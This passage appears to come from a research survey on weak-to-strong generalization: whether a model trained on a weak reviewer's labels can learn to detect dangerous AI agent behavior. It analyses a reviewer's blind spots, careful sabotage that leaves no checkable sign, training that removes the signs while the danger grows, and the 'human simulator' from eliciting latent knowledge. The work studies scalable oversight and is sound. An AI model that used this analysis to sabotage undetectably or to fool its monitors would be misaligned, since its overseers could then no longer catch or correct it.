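A developer may not know what the supervisor is relying on, especially if the supervisor is another neural network. Removing a test deletion from the student's input can also leave traces that the student could learn to look for, such as a comment that mentions the missing test. Even perfect removal doesn't make the student's view independent of the supervisor's. If deleted tests tend to accompany only obvious faults, the student may still learn to approve subtle ones.

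### Stopping early

In Oh and colleagues' model with abundant data, early stopping ends training before the wrong labels can erase a hard feature that the student has already learned. Moniri and Hassani warn against excessive training, which suggests that early stopping could also preserve features learned in pretraining. Burns and colleagues found that stopping early improved results on some of their tasks. It also matters in models whose features are random and fixed, where the student has no new features to learn.

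Stopping training early can't help a student that hasn't begun to learn the hard feature. Students usually learn simple features first, so one stopped early may have learned only those. It is also difficult to choose when to stop without true labels, because the student's agreement with the supervisor keeps improving after its accuracy begins to fall.

In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) propose a second round of training instead. They study tasks such as identifying birds in photographs where water birds usually appear over water and land birds over land. Minority cases have an unusual background. In their theory, a student with enough weak labels always beats its supervisor if minority cases are equally common in both models' training data. If the shares differ, the student can fail even with unlimited weak labels, and its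 advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference.

Their remedy is to train the student on the weak labels, then train it again on the cases where it is most confident. This consistently improved results across several image datasets and ten pairs of models when the two shares were far apart. But their theory assumes that the supervisor can represent the feature that really determines the label. If a student had learned to rely on deleted tests, it could be most confident in the cases where it followed that rule most closely.

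### Training predictors that must disagree

Another approach is to learn several rules that fit the labels and choose between them afterward. Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, trains one network with two or more output heads, each making its own predictions. All the heads must fit the labeled training cases. On a separate set of unlabeled cases, training pushes their predictions toward statistical independence, so that knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict another's. Requiring opposite answers wouldn't work, because one head could use the same feature as the other and reverse every prediction.

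The developer then obtains true labels for the cases on which the heads disagree most and keeps the head that gets the most of them right. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels by default, though a single label was sometimes enough. They also tested tasks in which an irrelevant feature predicted every training label perfectly. On these tasks, DivDis with four true labels outperformed two methods that fine-tuned a network on 128 true labels.

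In the code example, the labeled set could contain both-feature changes and some sound changes that engineers had checked line by line. A head that detects deleted tests and a head that detects hidden faults would both fit those labels. The unlabeled set would need to include easy-only and hard-only changes, where the two heads' outputs differ. Engineers could then investigate a few of these changes thoroughly.

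The reviewer's ordinary labels would undermine this method. If the labeled set included hard-only changes marked "harmless", the head that looks for hidden faults would no longer fit the training data, and training would push it away from the correct rule. Methods that give difficult examples more weight have a similar weakness. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) proposes repeating or rephrasing examples a small model is slow to learn, so the main model learns easy and difficult features at a more even pace. With weak labels, many of those examples could be ones the supervisor mislabeled.

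DivDis also can't guarantee that any head will find the intended feature. The heads might separate deleted tests from some unrelated property, such as the length of a change, and more heads may be needed when more rules are possible. Choosing among the heads requires true labels on the kind of case that the supervisor can't judge. The method is therefore practical only if a thorough investigation can establish the truth about a few such cases, even when checking all of them isn't feasible.

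## Can a student beat its supervisor without co-occurring features?

A student can outperform its supervisor without learning any hard features, if it fails to reproduce some of the supervisor's mistakes. Several theories describe how this happens, and none requires cases with both easy and hard features. Most concern regression, where each label is a number and a model's error is the average squared difference between its answers and the correct ones.

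### The misfit bound

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, relate a student's improvement to how poorly it fits the weak labels. They define its misfit as the average squared difference between its answers and the supervisor's, and prove that

student's true error ≤ supervisor's true error − misfit

Suppose two uncorrelated features, u and v, each have an average square of 1, and the correct answer is always 3u. The supervisor answers 2.7u + 0.9v. It is off by 0.3 along u and by 0.9 along v, so its squared error is 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.90. The student can represent u but not v, so its best fit to the weak labels is 2.7u. Its squared error is 0.81 against the weak labels (the misfit) and 0.09 against the correct answer.

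The student avoids all of the supervisor's error along v but reproduces all of its error along u. A student flexible enough to represent both features would fit the weak labels perfectly and reproduce the full error of 0.90.

The bound has three assumptions:

- The correct rule is among the rules the student could learn.
- Those rules form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. This is true if developers freeze a model and train only a final linear layer.
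- The student finds the rule in the set that is closest to the supervisor's.

The proof is geometric. Because the set is convex, a small step from the student's rule toward the correct one stays inside it, so the step can't bring the student closer to the supervisor. The lines from the student's rule to the supervisor's rule and to the correct rule therefore meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By the Pythagorean theorem, the supervisor's squared distance from the correct rule is at least the student's squared distance plus the misfit.

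A second version of the theorem allows for limited data and for a correct rule slightly outside the student's set, but it has extra error terms. The terms for limited data shrink in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of weak labels, so halving them takes 16 times as many labels.

In experiments on artificial tasks and three datasets of molecular properties, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain was close to the misfit. The extra terms can still matter, because on the Lipop dataset, students trained with eight different supervisors all had average errors 3% to 19% above the simple bound.

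A large misfit doesn't show that a student has improved. When the researchers swapped the models, so that the better one supervised the worse one, the misfit matched the student's loss in accuracy. The same happened when they pretrained both models on very little data, because the larger model then learned a worse representation than the smaller one. A developer who sees only that the student disagrees with its supervisor can't tell whether the student is better or worse.

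*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. It also relaxes the convexity assumption by combining k student models, which adds an error term that shrinks to zero as k grows.

### Which errors the student inherits

The misfit bound doesn't describe what the supervisor has learned. In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) compare the two models' internal representations. They divide each representation into a principal part, which affects answers on new cases, and a remainder, which mostly doesn't. The performance gap between a student trained on weak labels and the same model trained on true labels depends on the part of the correct answer that the student's principal representation can express and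 the supervisor's can't.

Hard features fit that description. If a hard feature is unrelated to everything the supervisor can represent, the theory predicts that the weakly trained student will miss the feature's whole contribution to the answer.

The student can still avoid other errors. In one of their examples, the student's representation contains the correct answer exactly, while the supervisor's contains a noisy copy of it. Because of the noise, the supervisor minimizes its error by giving answers that are 40% too small. Its error is then 0.40, of which 0.16 comes from the answers being too small and 0.24 from the noise that remains in them. The student inherits the 0.16 but avoids the 0.24, because its principal representation doesn't contain that noise.

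Xue and colleagues also tested a measure of this overlap that requires no labels. In experiments that included 52 large language models, lower values correlated strongly with better student performance. However, the measure has four adjustable settings, and when the researchers fine-tuned entire models, they had to use a rough substitute for the fixed representation in the theory.

### Fitting every label without copying the supervisor

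In the example with the noisy copy, the student fits its weak labels almost perfectly during training, including their noise. It memorizes the noise using a huge number of minor features, which have almost no effect on its answers to new cases. This is benign overfitting, where a model fits the errors in its training data but still generalizes well.

Wu and Sahai (2024), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, prove that a student can beat its supervisor without co-occurring features in an extreme case. The supervisor's labels are barely better than random guesses, and the student can represent the supervisor exactly. Both are linear classifiers with more features than training examples, and each learns the smallest weights that fit all its labels. The student also guesses at random when it has too few weak labels, but its accuracy approaches 100% when it has enough,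 even in some settings where the same student would fail if it trained only on the supervisor's small set of true labels.

The result shows that a student able to imitate its supervisor won't necessarily do so. But the result requires that the direction determining the true label be present in both models' features and stand out more clearly in the student's. The supervisor uses this direction, though too weakly to be accurate, so the student can recover it by averaging over many labels. A reviewer who can't detect hidden faults at all provides no such signal, unless the faults accompany something the reviewer can see.

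### Stopping before the student copies the errors

A student that would eventually copy its supervisor may do better partway through training. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, study networks with a random, fixed first layer, in which only the output layer learns. The supervisor has too few units to isolate the directions that matter, so its answers also depend on irrelevant ones. The student has many more units and learns the strongest directions in the data first. After training for time t, it has learned a share

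1 − e^(−λt)

of the supervisor's answer along a direction of strength λ.

To apply this to the earlier example, we let the student represent both features, with strengths of 1 for u and 0.01 for v. At t = 5, the student has learned 99% of the supervisor's answer along u but only 5% along v, and its squared error is about 0.10. By t = 500, it has also learned 99% of the answer along v, and its error has risen to 0.89, almost as high as the supervisor's.

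Medvedev and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations. When training stopped at the best time, the student's error was roughly the supervisor's error raised to the power 1.85, but when training ran to completion, the two errors were equal.

They also prove a limit on the improvement. If we scale errors so that a model that always answers zero has an error of 1, then

student's error ≥ ¾ × (supervisor's error)²

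Under a slightly tighter version of this bound, a supervisor with an error of 0.1 can't train a student with an error below about 0.009, and one with an error of 0.9 can't train a student with an error below about 0.65. Even in a chain of students, each learning from the last, the final student's error is at least a quarter of the square of the original supervisor's error.

This limit is compatible with Wu and Sahai's result, in which a nearly random supervisor trains a nearly perfect student, because the limit applies to squared error and their result to classification accuracy. A student whose answers all have the right sign but are far too small classifies perfectly and still has a squared error close to 1.

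The limit applies even if the student has excellent pretrained features, as long as it learns its output weights from zero. It doesn't apply to a student that starts from a pretrained rule already good at the task. Medvedev and colleagues compare such a student to a Chinese speaker listening to a non-speaker explain how to pronounce Chinese names.

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, a follow-up by Deborah Oliveira and Elliot Paquette, shows that a student can reach this quadratic rate when the correct rule has a single level of complexity. Training must stop after the student learns that level but before it reaches the limit of the supervisor's capacity, where most of the supervisor's errors are. These results rely on an approximation that the paper supports with simulations but doesn't prove.

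Training on a rule that mixes simple and complex parts may have no ideal stopping time. In one example, by the time the student has learned a small complex part, it has also begun to copy the supervisor's errors about the main, simpler part. The student's best possible error is then roughly the supervisor's error to the power 5/3. Ignoring constants, a supervisor with an error of 0.001 could train a student with an error of 0.00001, ten times the error the quadratic rate would give.

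If part of the correct rule is beyond the supervisor's capacity, stopping at a different time helps even less. In the paper's example, the part the supervisor hasn't learned puts a lower bound on the student's error at every stopping time, so the student improves by at most a constant factor. The paper concludes that the student can't recover the part of the rule that the supervisor couldn't represent.

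### How more weak labels can hurt

Limiting the number of weak labels can have a similar effect to stopping training early. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) gives the supervisor and student the same features and training method, and trains both to completion. The student is a linear model with p weights. If it has at least p weak labels, it copies the supervisor exactly. With fewer, the labels don't determine all the weights, and the student keeps only part of the supervisor's rule.

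The student keeps more of the supervision along the directions in which the data varies most. If the supervisor is mostly right along those directions and mostly wrong along the others, the student loses more error than signal. If the data varies equally in every direction, the student loses both at the same rate and can't improve on its supervisor.

In one simulation, the models had 400 weights and the supervisor learned from 200 noisy true labels. The student did better than the supervisor once it had about 18 weak labels, though this advantage must disappear by 400 weak labels. With noisier labels and a different data distribution, the student did better than the supervisor with 1 or 2 weak labels, worse with 3 to 29, and better again with 30 or more.

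Zeinalpour and Najafi also study students with more random features than their supervisors. Whichever is scarcer, weak labels or student features, determines how much of the supervisor's error reaches the student. More labels only help when features are scarcer, but when labels are scarcer, adding too many can eliminate the student's gain. They cite a 2025 study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, which found that beyond some point, more teacher labels drove the student's advantage toward zero, even when the student was much more capable.

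### What happens to a blind spot

These mechanisms remove errors the student can't fit, hasn't fitted yet, or fits in a way that doesn't affect new cases. The code reviewer's blind spot is different because the student can represent what is missing.

Let D measure whether a change deletes a needed test and F whether it hides a fault, each scaled to have an average of 0 and an average square of 1. Suppose the correct harm score is D + F and the reviewer's score is D. The reviewer's average squared error is 1 because it ignores F. A linear student that can represent both features will eventually fit the reviewer's scores perfectly by using D alone. Its misfit and gain are then both zero, however often the two features occur together.

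Early stopping can help this student, but how much it helps depends on where the student starts and whether the features are correlated. The table shows the results when the two features have equal strength.

| Student's starting rule | Correlation between D and F | Lowest error during training | Error after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always answers 0 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
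| F, from pretraining | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

If the student starts from zero and the features are uncorrelated, training on the reviewer's scores never puts any weight on F. If they are correlated, F helps predict the scores for a while. At its best, the student's rule is about 0.85D + 0.13F, but further training removes F. This small gain comes from co-occurrence. A network that learns its own features can gain much more from cases with both features, as Oh and colleagues proved, but it needs those cases too.

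The student in the last row already treats hidden faults as harmful when training begins. It learns about deleted tests from the reviewer while forgetting about hidden faults, and its error is lowest halfway through both changes. This student doesn't need co-occurring features, but only because it had already learned about hidden faults, which the reviewer couldn't teach it.

### Demski's argument about very strong students

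In a November 2025 post, also titled *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski asks what should happen as the gap between supervisor and student grows. He compares the student to someone learning from a textbook full of typos. A reader who considers only grammatical sentences can't learn the typos and will learn roughly what a corrected book would have taught them. But a strong enough student could also model how the typos arise. Given enough weak labels, it should then learn to imitate its supervisor, much as human students often learn to give the answer their teacher wants.

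Demski adds that the student may need to be much stronger than its supervisor before this happens. He compares this to emulating an old game console, which takes a far more powerful computer than the console itself. A student can contain every hypothesis its supervisor uses and still lack one that matches the supervisor's mixture of them. His original example was a supervisor that splits its probability between a coin always landing heads and always landing tails. Sampling its predictions one flip at a time produces a random sequence of heads and tails, which neither hypothesis describes.

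A reader objected that it was unfair to expect the student to have a 50-50 hypothesis when the supervisor's only hypotheses are all heads and all tails. Demski agreed that the example was confusing and offered another, in which 90% of the supervisor's outputs are aligned with what people want and 10% are misaligned. A student whose only hypotheses are "aligned" and "misaligned" will settle on "aligned", which fits better, and so surpass its supervisor. A student that also has a "90% aligned" hypothesis should learn to copy the mixture. Demski noted that this model probably understates the role of gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks.

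That could happen quickly. If the "aligned" hypothesis gives each output a 1% chance of being misaligned, then after 100 outputs, 10 of them misaligned, the evidence favors "90% aligned" over "aligned" by a factor of almost two million. Even a student that strongly preferred "aligned" at first would abandon it after a few hundred outputs.

This outcome isn't inevitable, because the student in Wu and Sahai's theorem can represent its supervisor and still does better. However, the theorem covers students with more features than weak labels, while Demski's argument concerns a student with unlimited labels. In Medvedev and colleagues' model, and in Zeinalpour and Najafi's, a student with enough capacity, labels and training time copies its supervisor exactly.

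Pretraining affects the argument in two ways. If the student improves by drawing on behavior it saw in pretraining, Demski expects its performance to be limited to roughly the best of that behavior, which in many domains is the best human performance. If the pretraining data includes many of the supervisor's outputs, imitating the supervisor may be easy for the student.

Demski proposes treating weak labels as a limited amount of evidence. Each label would shift the student's beliefs without making it certain, for example by doubling the odds of a claim, and later labels would count for less and less, so their total influence would stay bounded. Someone would have to decide how much evidence the labels are worth, and he says he hasn't worked out the formal details. He also doesn't expect the proposal to make superhuman performance more likely, or to help with cases unlike those in training.

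## What happens when dangerous behavior rarely comes with a checkable sign?

Weak labels can teach a hard feature only if the supervisor labels cases that have the feature differently from cases that don't. For dangerous behavior, that difference may be very small, because the behavior is rare and a reviewer may see nothing unusual in most of it.

To check the earlier assumptions one at a time, suppose an AI agent produces a million transcripts (records of its work), and 1,000 of them contain dangerous behavior. Only 20 of those 1,000 have a checkable sign. The reviewer flags those 20, labels the other 980 safe, and mistakenly flags 0.1% of the benign transcripts.

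| | Flagged | Labeled safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Benign | 999 | 998,001 | 999,000 |
| Total | 1,019 | 998,981 | 1,000,000 |

The reviewer labels 99.8% of transcripts correctly but misses 98% of the dangerous ones, and 98% of the flags are false alarms. Someone who never flagged anything would label slightly more transcripts correctly. What a student can learn from these labels depends on which dangerous transcripts carry the sign and whether the student can detect it.

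### Random signs that the student can't see

Suppose the signs occur at random among the dangerous transcripts, and the false alarms occur at random among the benign ones. The student doesn't see the signs, perhaps because they're in a server log that only the reviewer reads, but it can tell dangerous work from benign work in other ways.

Blum and Mitchell's argument then applies. The flag rate is 2% for every kind of dangerous transcript and 0.1% for every kind of benign one, so a student that learned these rates exactly would rank every dangerous transcript above every benign one.

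The high share of false alarms doesn't prevent this. Blanchard and colleagues require only that the share of flagged cases that are benign and the share of unflagged cases that are dangerous add up to less than 1. Either share can be very close to 1 if the other is small enough. Here the sum is 0.980 + 0.001 = 0.981.

*Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys a neighboring field that studies the same problem without false alarms. In its data, some positive cases have labels and everything else has none. Medical records, for example, list a patient's diagnoses but not the diseases that no doctor has noticed. Most methods assume that every positive case has the same chance of getting a label. This assumption preserves the ranking, as in Blum and Mitchell's argument, even if the chance is only 2%.

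The student's evidence about dangerous behavior comes from only 20 true flags among 1,019. If the student already had a concept that picked out exactly the 1,000 dangerous transcripts, 20 flags would be plenty of evidence, because the false-alarm rate on benign transcripts would produce only about one flag among those 1,000. But the student has to find that concept among all the others it could use.

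Marty and colleagues' compression account, in which a rule must save more bits than it takes to describe, gives a rough idea of how hard this is. Knowing which transcripts are dangerous saves only about 59 bits across the million labels. That might be enough for a pretrained student that needs only a small adjustment to use a concept of danger, but it wouldn't be enough for one that had to build a complicated rule from scratch.

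Rarity makes the evidence weaker, but a developer can compensate by collecting more transcripts or reducing false alarms. Ten million transcripts with the same proportions would provide about 590 bits instead of the original 59. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.001% with the original number of transcripts would provide about 170. In the theory of Liu and colleagues, rarity alone doesn't prevent weak-to-strong generalization, although their supervisor, unlike the reviewer, can represent the feature that determines the label.

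Turning the ranking into yes-or-no answers is also difficult. Rebalancing puts the cutoff at the overall flag rate of 0.1019%, barely above the 0.1% flag rate for benign transcripts. A student that slightly overestimated the flag rate for some kind of benign work would classify all of that work as dangerous. Having engineers investigate the transcripts at the top of the ranking would be safer.

Even that could fail if the false alarms aren't random. Suppose all 999 are among 20,000 transcripts of harmless security tests. The flag rate for these transcripts is then 5%, and the student ranks them above the dangerous ones.

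### A sign that the student can see

Suppose the sign appears in the transcripts the student reads, and the reviewer flags a transcript exactly when it contains the sign. The 999 false alarms are then benign transcripts that contain it, such as ones where the agent deletes an obsolete test.

A student can now predict every label by looking for the sign, which saves all of the roughly 11,600 bits otherwise needed to describe the labels. Once the student uses the sign, knowing which transcripts are dangerous saves nothing more, because the sign alone determines whether a transcript is flagged. The evidence about danger has fallen from 59 bits to zero, and it stays there however many transcripts the developer collects.

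The student will therefore label the 980 dangerous transcripts without a checkable sign as safe, and training rewards it for doing so. A student that correctly identified every dangerous transcript would contradict 1,979 of the reviewer's labels.

This failure happens because the flags depend entirely on something the student can detect, not because of rarity. If half of the million transcripts were dangerous and half of those carried the sign, the student would have 250,000 cases with both features, but it could still fit every label without learning about danger.

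A network may still learn the hard feature along the way, as Oh and colleagues proved for their model. But their proof requires cases with both features to outnumber cases with only the hard one, and in the original million transcripts the hard-only cases are 49 times as common.

### A kind of danger that never carries a sign

Suppose the student again can't see the signs, but the dangerous transcripts come in two kinds. In 900 of them the agent commits careless sabotage, and in 100 it commits careful sabotage that never leaves a sign. All 20 signs are on careless transcripts, so those transcripts have a flag rate of 2.2%.

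The student can learn to rank careless sabotage as more suspicious than benign work. But the reviewer would flag careful sabotage only by accident. If that happens as often as it does with benign work, the labels can't help the student tell the two apart. If it happens less often, the student will rank careful sabotage as less suspicious than benign work.

The reviewer's average performance hides this problem. The reviewer flags 2% of all 1,000 dangerous transcripts, a far higher rate than for benign ones, so it still counts as weakly useful.

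Flag rates can differ between kinds of danger without any of them being zero. Bekker and Davis describe positive cases that are less likely to be labeled because they look more like negative ones, such as diseases with few symptoms. They show that the ranking of cases is preserved if clearer positives are always more likely to be labeled. This result assumes that negative cases are never labeled. If there are false alarms, each kind of danger must also be flagged more often than benign cases.

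For example, suppose the 1,000 dangerous transcripts are evenly divided between careless sabotage, with a flag rate of 3.8%, and careful sabotage, with a rate of 0.2%. With unlimited data, the student would rank both kinds above benign work. But a million transcripts would include 19 flags on careless sabotage and only one on careful sabotage, and a small group of benign transcripts could easily have a false alarm rate of 0.2% too.

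If the developer knows how the chance of a flag varies, the student's training can correct for it, for example by counting each flag on careful sabotage 19 times as heavily as a flag on careless sabotage. But no weight can correct for a flag rate of zero. The developer may also not know what the chance depends on. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) points out that the chance of a flag can depend on variables that don't appear in the data.

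### Which assumptions fail

The table compares the three versions of the example with the assumptions behind the main theorems.

| Assumption | Random signs, hidden from the student | Sign the student can see | Some danger never carries a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer flags dangerous cases more often than benign ones (Blum and Mitchell) | Holds | Holds | Holds on average, but not for careful sabotage |
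| Given the true label, flags are independent of what the student sees (Blum and Mitchell) | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| The reviewer mislabels fewer than half the cases in each class (Lang and colleagues) | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Mislabeled cases have enough correctly labeled neighbors (Lang and colleagues) | Holds | Fails if the student can copy the reviewer exactly | Fails for careful sabotage |

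The reviewer mislabels 98% of the dangerous class, so Lang and colleagues' bounds don't apply to any of these versions. With random hidden signs, Blum and Mitchell's argument still produces a correct ranking, because it doesn't require either flag rate to exceed one half.

When careful sabotage never comes with a checkable sign, treating it as a separate class doesn't help, because the reviewer mislabels essentially all of it. In Shin and colleagues' terms, there are no cases with both easy and hard features from which to learn what it looks like.

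### Errors that all point the same way

In the earlier example, the supervisor correctly labeled 95 of the 100 cases with both features and, by guessing, 50 of the 100 cases with only the hard feature, so 72.5% of its labels were right.

Now suppose that all 200 cases are dangerous and that the supervisor labels every hard-only case safe, as the code reviewer does. The number of correct labels falls to 95 + 0 = 95, or 47.5%. A student that uses only the hard feature and minimizes plain error will call all 200 cases safe, because that answer contradicts 95 labels while the correct answer contradicts 105. More data of the same kind would make the student more certain to learn the wrong answer.

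If every case with only the hard feature gets the wrong label, more than about 53% of hard-feature cases must also have the easy feature for most of their labels to be correct. In the million transcripts, 2% of hard-feature cases have both.

The direction of the errors matters even when their number stays the same. Suppose half the cases in each group are dangerous and half are safe, and the hard feature takes a different form in each. A supervisor that labels every hard-only case safe is right about half of them, so 145 of the 200 labels are correct, just as with random guesses. The share of each kind that gets labeled "dangerous" is very different, though:

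| Supervisor's labels on hard-only cases | Dangerous cases labeled "dangerous" | Safe cases labeled "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 72.5% | 27.5% |
| Always "safe" | 47.5% | 2.5% |

A cutoff of one half perfectly separates dangerous cases from safe ones when the labels are random guesses, but it misses every dangerous case when the labels are always "safe", even though the supervisor's overall accuracy is the same.

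Rebalancing would fix this by lowering the cutoff to 25%, but only for a student that can't see the easy feature.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

A student that calls the 980 transcripts safe may still represent the danger in them. Training a model to report such facts is the problem Christiano and colleagues call "eliciting latent knowledge." In the general version of their vault example, a planning procedure searches for actions whose predicted camera footage looks good, and some of those actions make the footage look good by tampering with the cameras.

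*ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of this work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In the transcripts, the student's internal representation might separate dangerous work from benign work very well, but the labels train the student to translate that representation into what the reviewer would believe. This makes the student a version of the human simulator from the vault example.

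The labels alone can't show the developer that this has happened. Blanchard and colleagues point out that noisy labels are always consistent with no noise, in which case the flagged transcripts are the dangerous ones. Other combinations of noise rates and true classes fit the same labels. To choose one combination, they assume that neither true class is partly made up of the other, which singles out the combination with the most noise.

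Even a developer who knew that the reviewer had correctly flagged 20 transcripts couldn't tell from that number how many were dangerous in total. The 20 could be 2% of 1,000 dangerous transcripts or the only dangerous ones. Bekker and Davis show that the share of positive cases and their chance of getting a label determine each other, so the developer has to find out one of them independently or add further assumptions.

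The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for training methods that would favor honest reporting, and awarded them to 32 of the 197 proposals it received. *ELK prize results*, its account of the contest, discusses a proposal by Sam Marks that closely resembles the idea of correctly labeled neighbors.

In a hypothetical series of robberies, the thief puts a screen in front of the camera showing a video of the diamond still in place. The screen takes a second to go up in the first robbery, half a second in the next, and so on. By the tenth, it goes up between two frames, so nobody watching the video can notice.

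The ninth and tenth robberies are almost identical, so the direct translator gives almost the same answers about both. The human simulator reports a theft in each of the first nine but reports that the diamond is safe in the tenth. Marks proposed penalizing reporters whose answers change a lot when the world changes only a little. In our terms, the ninth robbery has both the easy and the hard feature, the tenth has only the hard one, and the penalty encourages the student to treat them alike.

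A small change is hard to define. Comparing the model's internal states may not work, because similar states might represent very different situations. If the model described the world in sentences, for example, adding the word "not" would change a sentence only slightly but greatly change its meaning. The direct translator would then have to change its answers abruptly, and the penalty could favor the human simulator. The center had found no definition of continuity that avoided such problems.

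Another proposal was to reward reporters for giving different answers about situations that look the same on camera. A reporter could earn this reward without being honest, by using irrelevant details of the model's internal state to choose among explanations that fit the video. Similarly, a student trained on the transcripts could give different answers about cases with no checkable sign without separating the dangerous ones from the benign ones.

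### How training can remove the sign

A developer might use the reviewer's flags to train the agent as well as the student, by penalizing the behavior that the reviewer flags. This can remove the checkable signs while leaving most of the dangerous behavior in place. If training eliminated exactly what the reviewer flagged, all 20 dangerous transcripts with a sign would disappear, but the 980 without one would remain, so the number of dangerous transcripts would fall by only 2%.

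It could also make the danger more common. Suppose dangerous behavior earns the agent one extra point of reward, perhaps because skipping a safety check lets it finish sooner, and each flag costs P points. We ignore the false alarms. With a 2% chance of a flag, dangerous behavior earns on average

1 − 0.02P

points more than safe work. The penalty has to exceed 50 points before danger stops paying on average.

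A penalty of 100 points would make the average reward for dangerous behavior −1, but the reward would be −99 with the sign and still +1 without it. If the agent can behave dangerously without showing the sign, training will favor that. For instance, a coding agent might stop deleting tests and instead write faults that the existing tests don't catch.

Suppose each round of training doubles a behavior's frequency relative to safe work for each point of reward it earns above safe work, and halves it for each point below. After three rounds, dangerous behavior with a checkable sign has almost disappeared, while dangerous behavior without one has grown from 980 transcripts per million to about 7,800. This can happen without the agent intending to hide anything, because training makes better-rewarded behavior more common.

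The result could be much better if the same tendency produces dangerous behavior both with and without a checkable sign, and the agent can't easily separate the two. A large enough penalty on the cases with a sign would then weaken the tendency itself and reduce both kinds. The outcome depends on how the penalty generalizes, which is the same uncertainty that affects the student.

*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, draws a related distinction between updates that improve the true outcome and those that improve only the measured score. It lists as open problems how to separate the two and how to limit the damage from the second kind over a long training run. It also suggests training two reward models on different features and testing whether a sudden divergence between them is a sign that an agent is starting to exploit its reward.

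Losing the signs also harms the student's training, because the 20 dangerous transcripts with signs were its only correctly labeled examples of danger. Training an agent against the sign can remove even these few signs while the dangerous behavior continues. The reviewer might not notice, since the number of flags would fall from 1,019 to about 999 whether the danger or only the signs had disappeared.

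### Can pretrained concepts fill the gap?

In the examples so far, the student learns almost everything from the labels, but a pretrained student starts with concepts of its own. If it groups sabotage that carries a checkable sign with sabotage that doesn't, it may extend what it learns about one to the other. This could even extend to careful sabotage that never carries a sign, because the student could learn from careless sabotage that sabotage in general is dangerous.

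This kind of extension can happen. In Lang and colleagues' experiment with movie reviews, the student with a pretrained representation also classified most of the unlabeled reviews correctly.

However, the movie-review labels were much more helpful than the code reviewer's. The movie supervisor abstained on reviews that its rules didn't cover, so the student could extend its concept of a negative review without contradicting any labels. The code reviewer labels all 980 dangerous transcripts that lack the sign as safe, which trains the student not to extend its concept of danger correctly. The movie supervisor was also right about most of the reviews it labeled, while only 2% of the code reviewer's flags are on dangerous transcripts, so a student that looked for what the flagged transcripts had in common would mostly learn about false alarms.

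Pretrained concepts should therefore help most when training is brief, false alarms are few, and the labels on cases without the sign have little influence. If the student can detect the sign, training it until it fits every label pushes it away from the right concept, even if it started with that concept.

However, the Alignment Research Center's counterexamples are weaker evidence of failure than they may seem. The center looks for methods that work in the worst case, so it rejects any method for which it can describe a plausible failure, even an unlikely one. When discussing proposals to compress a model's internal state, the center said it expected the best compressor to use something like direct translation in some places and something more like human imitation in others. A student's answers might similarly reflect its own representations for some kinds of danger and the reviewer's beliefs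 for others.

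## What have experiments with language models found?

Experiments with pretrained models can test whether a student adopts the intended rule or copies its supervisor. Most report an average score over all test cases, which can rise while the student stays wrong on every hard-only case. Experiments provide better evidence when they control what the supervisor can see, separately analyze the cases it gets wrong, or test for behavior it would miss.

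### The first results, with GPT-4

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. Their largest student had used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as their smallest supervisor, which performed at roughly the level of GPT-2. These are the shares of the performance gap that the students recovered:

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
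| 22 yes-or-no language tasks | About 25% with the smallest supervisor and largest student; often above 50% for the largest students | A "confidence loss", which raised the 25% to nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; sometimes above 40% when the two models were close in size | Passing the labels through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modeling | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the conversations without preference labels, which added 10 to 20 points |

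The poorest results came from reward modeling, in which a model predicts which of several chatbot responses people would prefer. This task is the closest to the real problem, because developers use these predictions to train chatbots.

The confidence loss trains the student toward a blend of the supervisor's label and the student's own current answer. For the largest students, their own answer eventually received three quarters of the weight. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 30% and the student answers "yes". The training target is then

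0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825

Training now pushes the student toward "yes", although the supervisor leans toward "no". This helps if the student is usually correct when the two disagree, but if the student has already learned to look only for deleted tests, it strengthens that rule.

The method also needs an estimate of how common each answer is. Burns and colleagues had balanced their language datasets, so they treated the highest-scoring half of each batch as the student's "yes" answers. They reported poor results from related losses when one answer was much more common than the other, as it would be for dangerous behavior.

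The rate at which students agreed with their supervisors was often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy, so the students must have copied some mistakes. For example, if a supervisor makes 30 mistakes in 100 cases and the student disagrees with it on only 20, the student copies at least 10 of the mistakes.

Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to imitate. That is encouraging, but a student can avoid copying mistakes without learning hard features. If Demski's argument about very strong students is right, the trend should reverse once students can model their supervisors well.

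Copying also got worse during training when the gap between the models was large. On the language tasks, using true labels to choose when to stop training raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points over training to the end, and by about 10 points over using the weak labels, which is all a developer could do in practice.

### When the supervisor's mistakes are easy to copy

Besides their caveats about imitation and pretraining, Burns and colleagues warned that people may make different kinds of mistakes than small models do. Their tests with artificial mistakes suggest that this difference matters a great deal.

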